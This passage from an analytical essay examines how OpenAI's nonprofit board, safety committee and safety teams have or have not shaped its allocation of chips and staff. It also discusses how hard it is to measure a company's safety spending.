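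Counting teams is even less reliable. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company disbanded two safety teams before she left at the end of 2024. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four over roughly two years, but its source is a careers blog. People from a disbanded team may also continue the same work elsewhere in the company.

A company that wanted to publish the share of its chips that goes to safety would first have to decide which uses count as safety. Suppose the invented company has 50,000 chips, with 5,000 for safety research, 3,000 for monitoring and 2,000 for tests before release. It could accurately report a share of 10% if it counted only research, or 20% if it counted all three. The 20% figure could grow for years without safety researchers getting more chips, because monitoring expands with the number of models the company runs.

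### How the predictions have done

The prediction that a nonprofit or trust exercises control mainly through appointments and vetoes fits OpenAI well. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and its committee delayed model releases, but neither is known to have moved chips or staff between teams. Secrecy probably exaggerates this contrast, because transfers of chips may never become public, whereas the dismissal of a chief executive is quickly reported. Altman's dismissal was also reversed within days. The directors had the formal authority to remove him, but they couldn't do so without risking the loss of the staff and investors the company depended on.

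There is less to say about the prediction that control reaches resources through executives, pay and reports, because mission controllers have hardly tried it. Altman ran OpenAI before and after its board changed in 2023, and within six months of that change the company had disbanded its Superalignment team. A simpler explanation is that the executives kept their own priorities and neither the old nor the new directors stopped them, though the new directors may instead have changed the allocation without changing the executives. The largest known shifts towards security and safety came in 2026, after accidents, under the same chief executives. The theory made no prediction about accidents, but a board that wants to move resources may have its best chance just after one, when executives want much the same thing.

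OpenAI's old board counts somewhat against the prediction that directors without a financial stake monitor less. Its outside directors held no shares in OpenAI but still took the most drastic step open to them. According to McCauley, though, they had known too little for years, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Both could be true if directors who believe in a mission will act in a crisis but can't make up for poor information in ordinary times.

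The evidence is strongest that the need for capital and staff shapes what these companies do. Employees and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023, and the company's alignment researchers apparently lost chips to other uses while its products were growing fast. The pauses of 2026 are a partial exception, since OpenAI says that securing its research was very costly and caused delays. But it restarted its largest run within weeks, and stronger security also protects a company's sales. A better test would be whether either company keeps giving more chips to research with no commercial value when money is short.

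This evidence comes from very few companies. Most of it concerns OpenAI, partly because a court made its directors answer questions under oath. Nobody has yet questioned Anthropic's trustees that way, so Anthropic may appear calmer only because outsiders have seen less. It is also impossible to observe how OpenAI would have behaved with an ordinary board. Meta is the closest comparison, but besides having no nonprofit above it, it differs from OpenAI in its products, its wealth and its founder's control. If OpenAI published the length of each delay Kolter described and the number of models his committee had reviewed, outsiders could at least judge whether the committee was changing management's plans or mostly approving them after a short delay.
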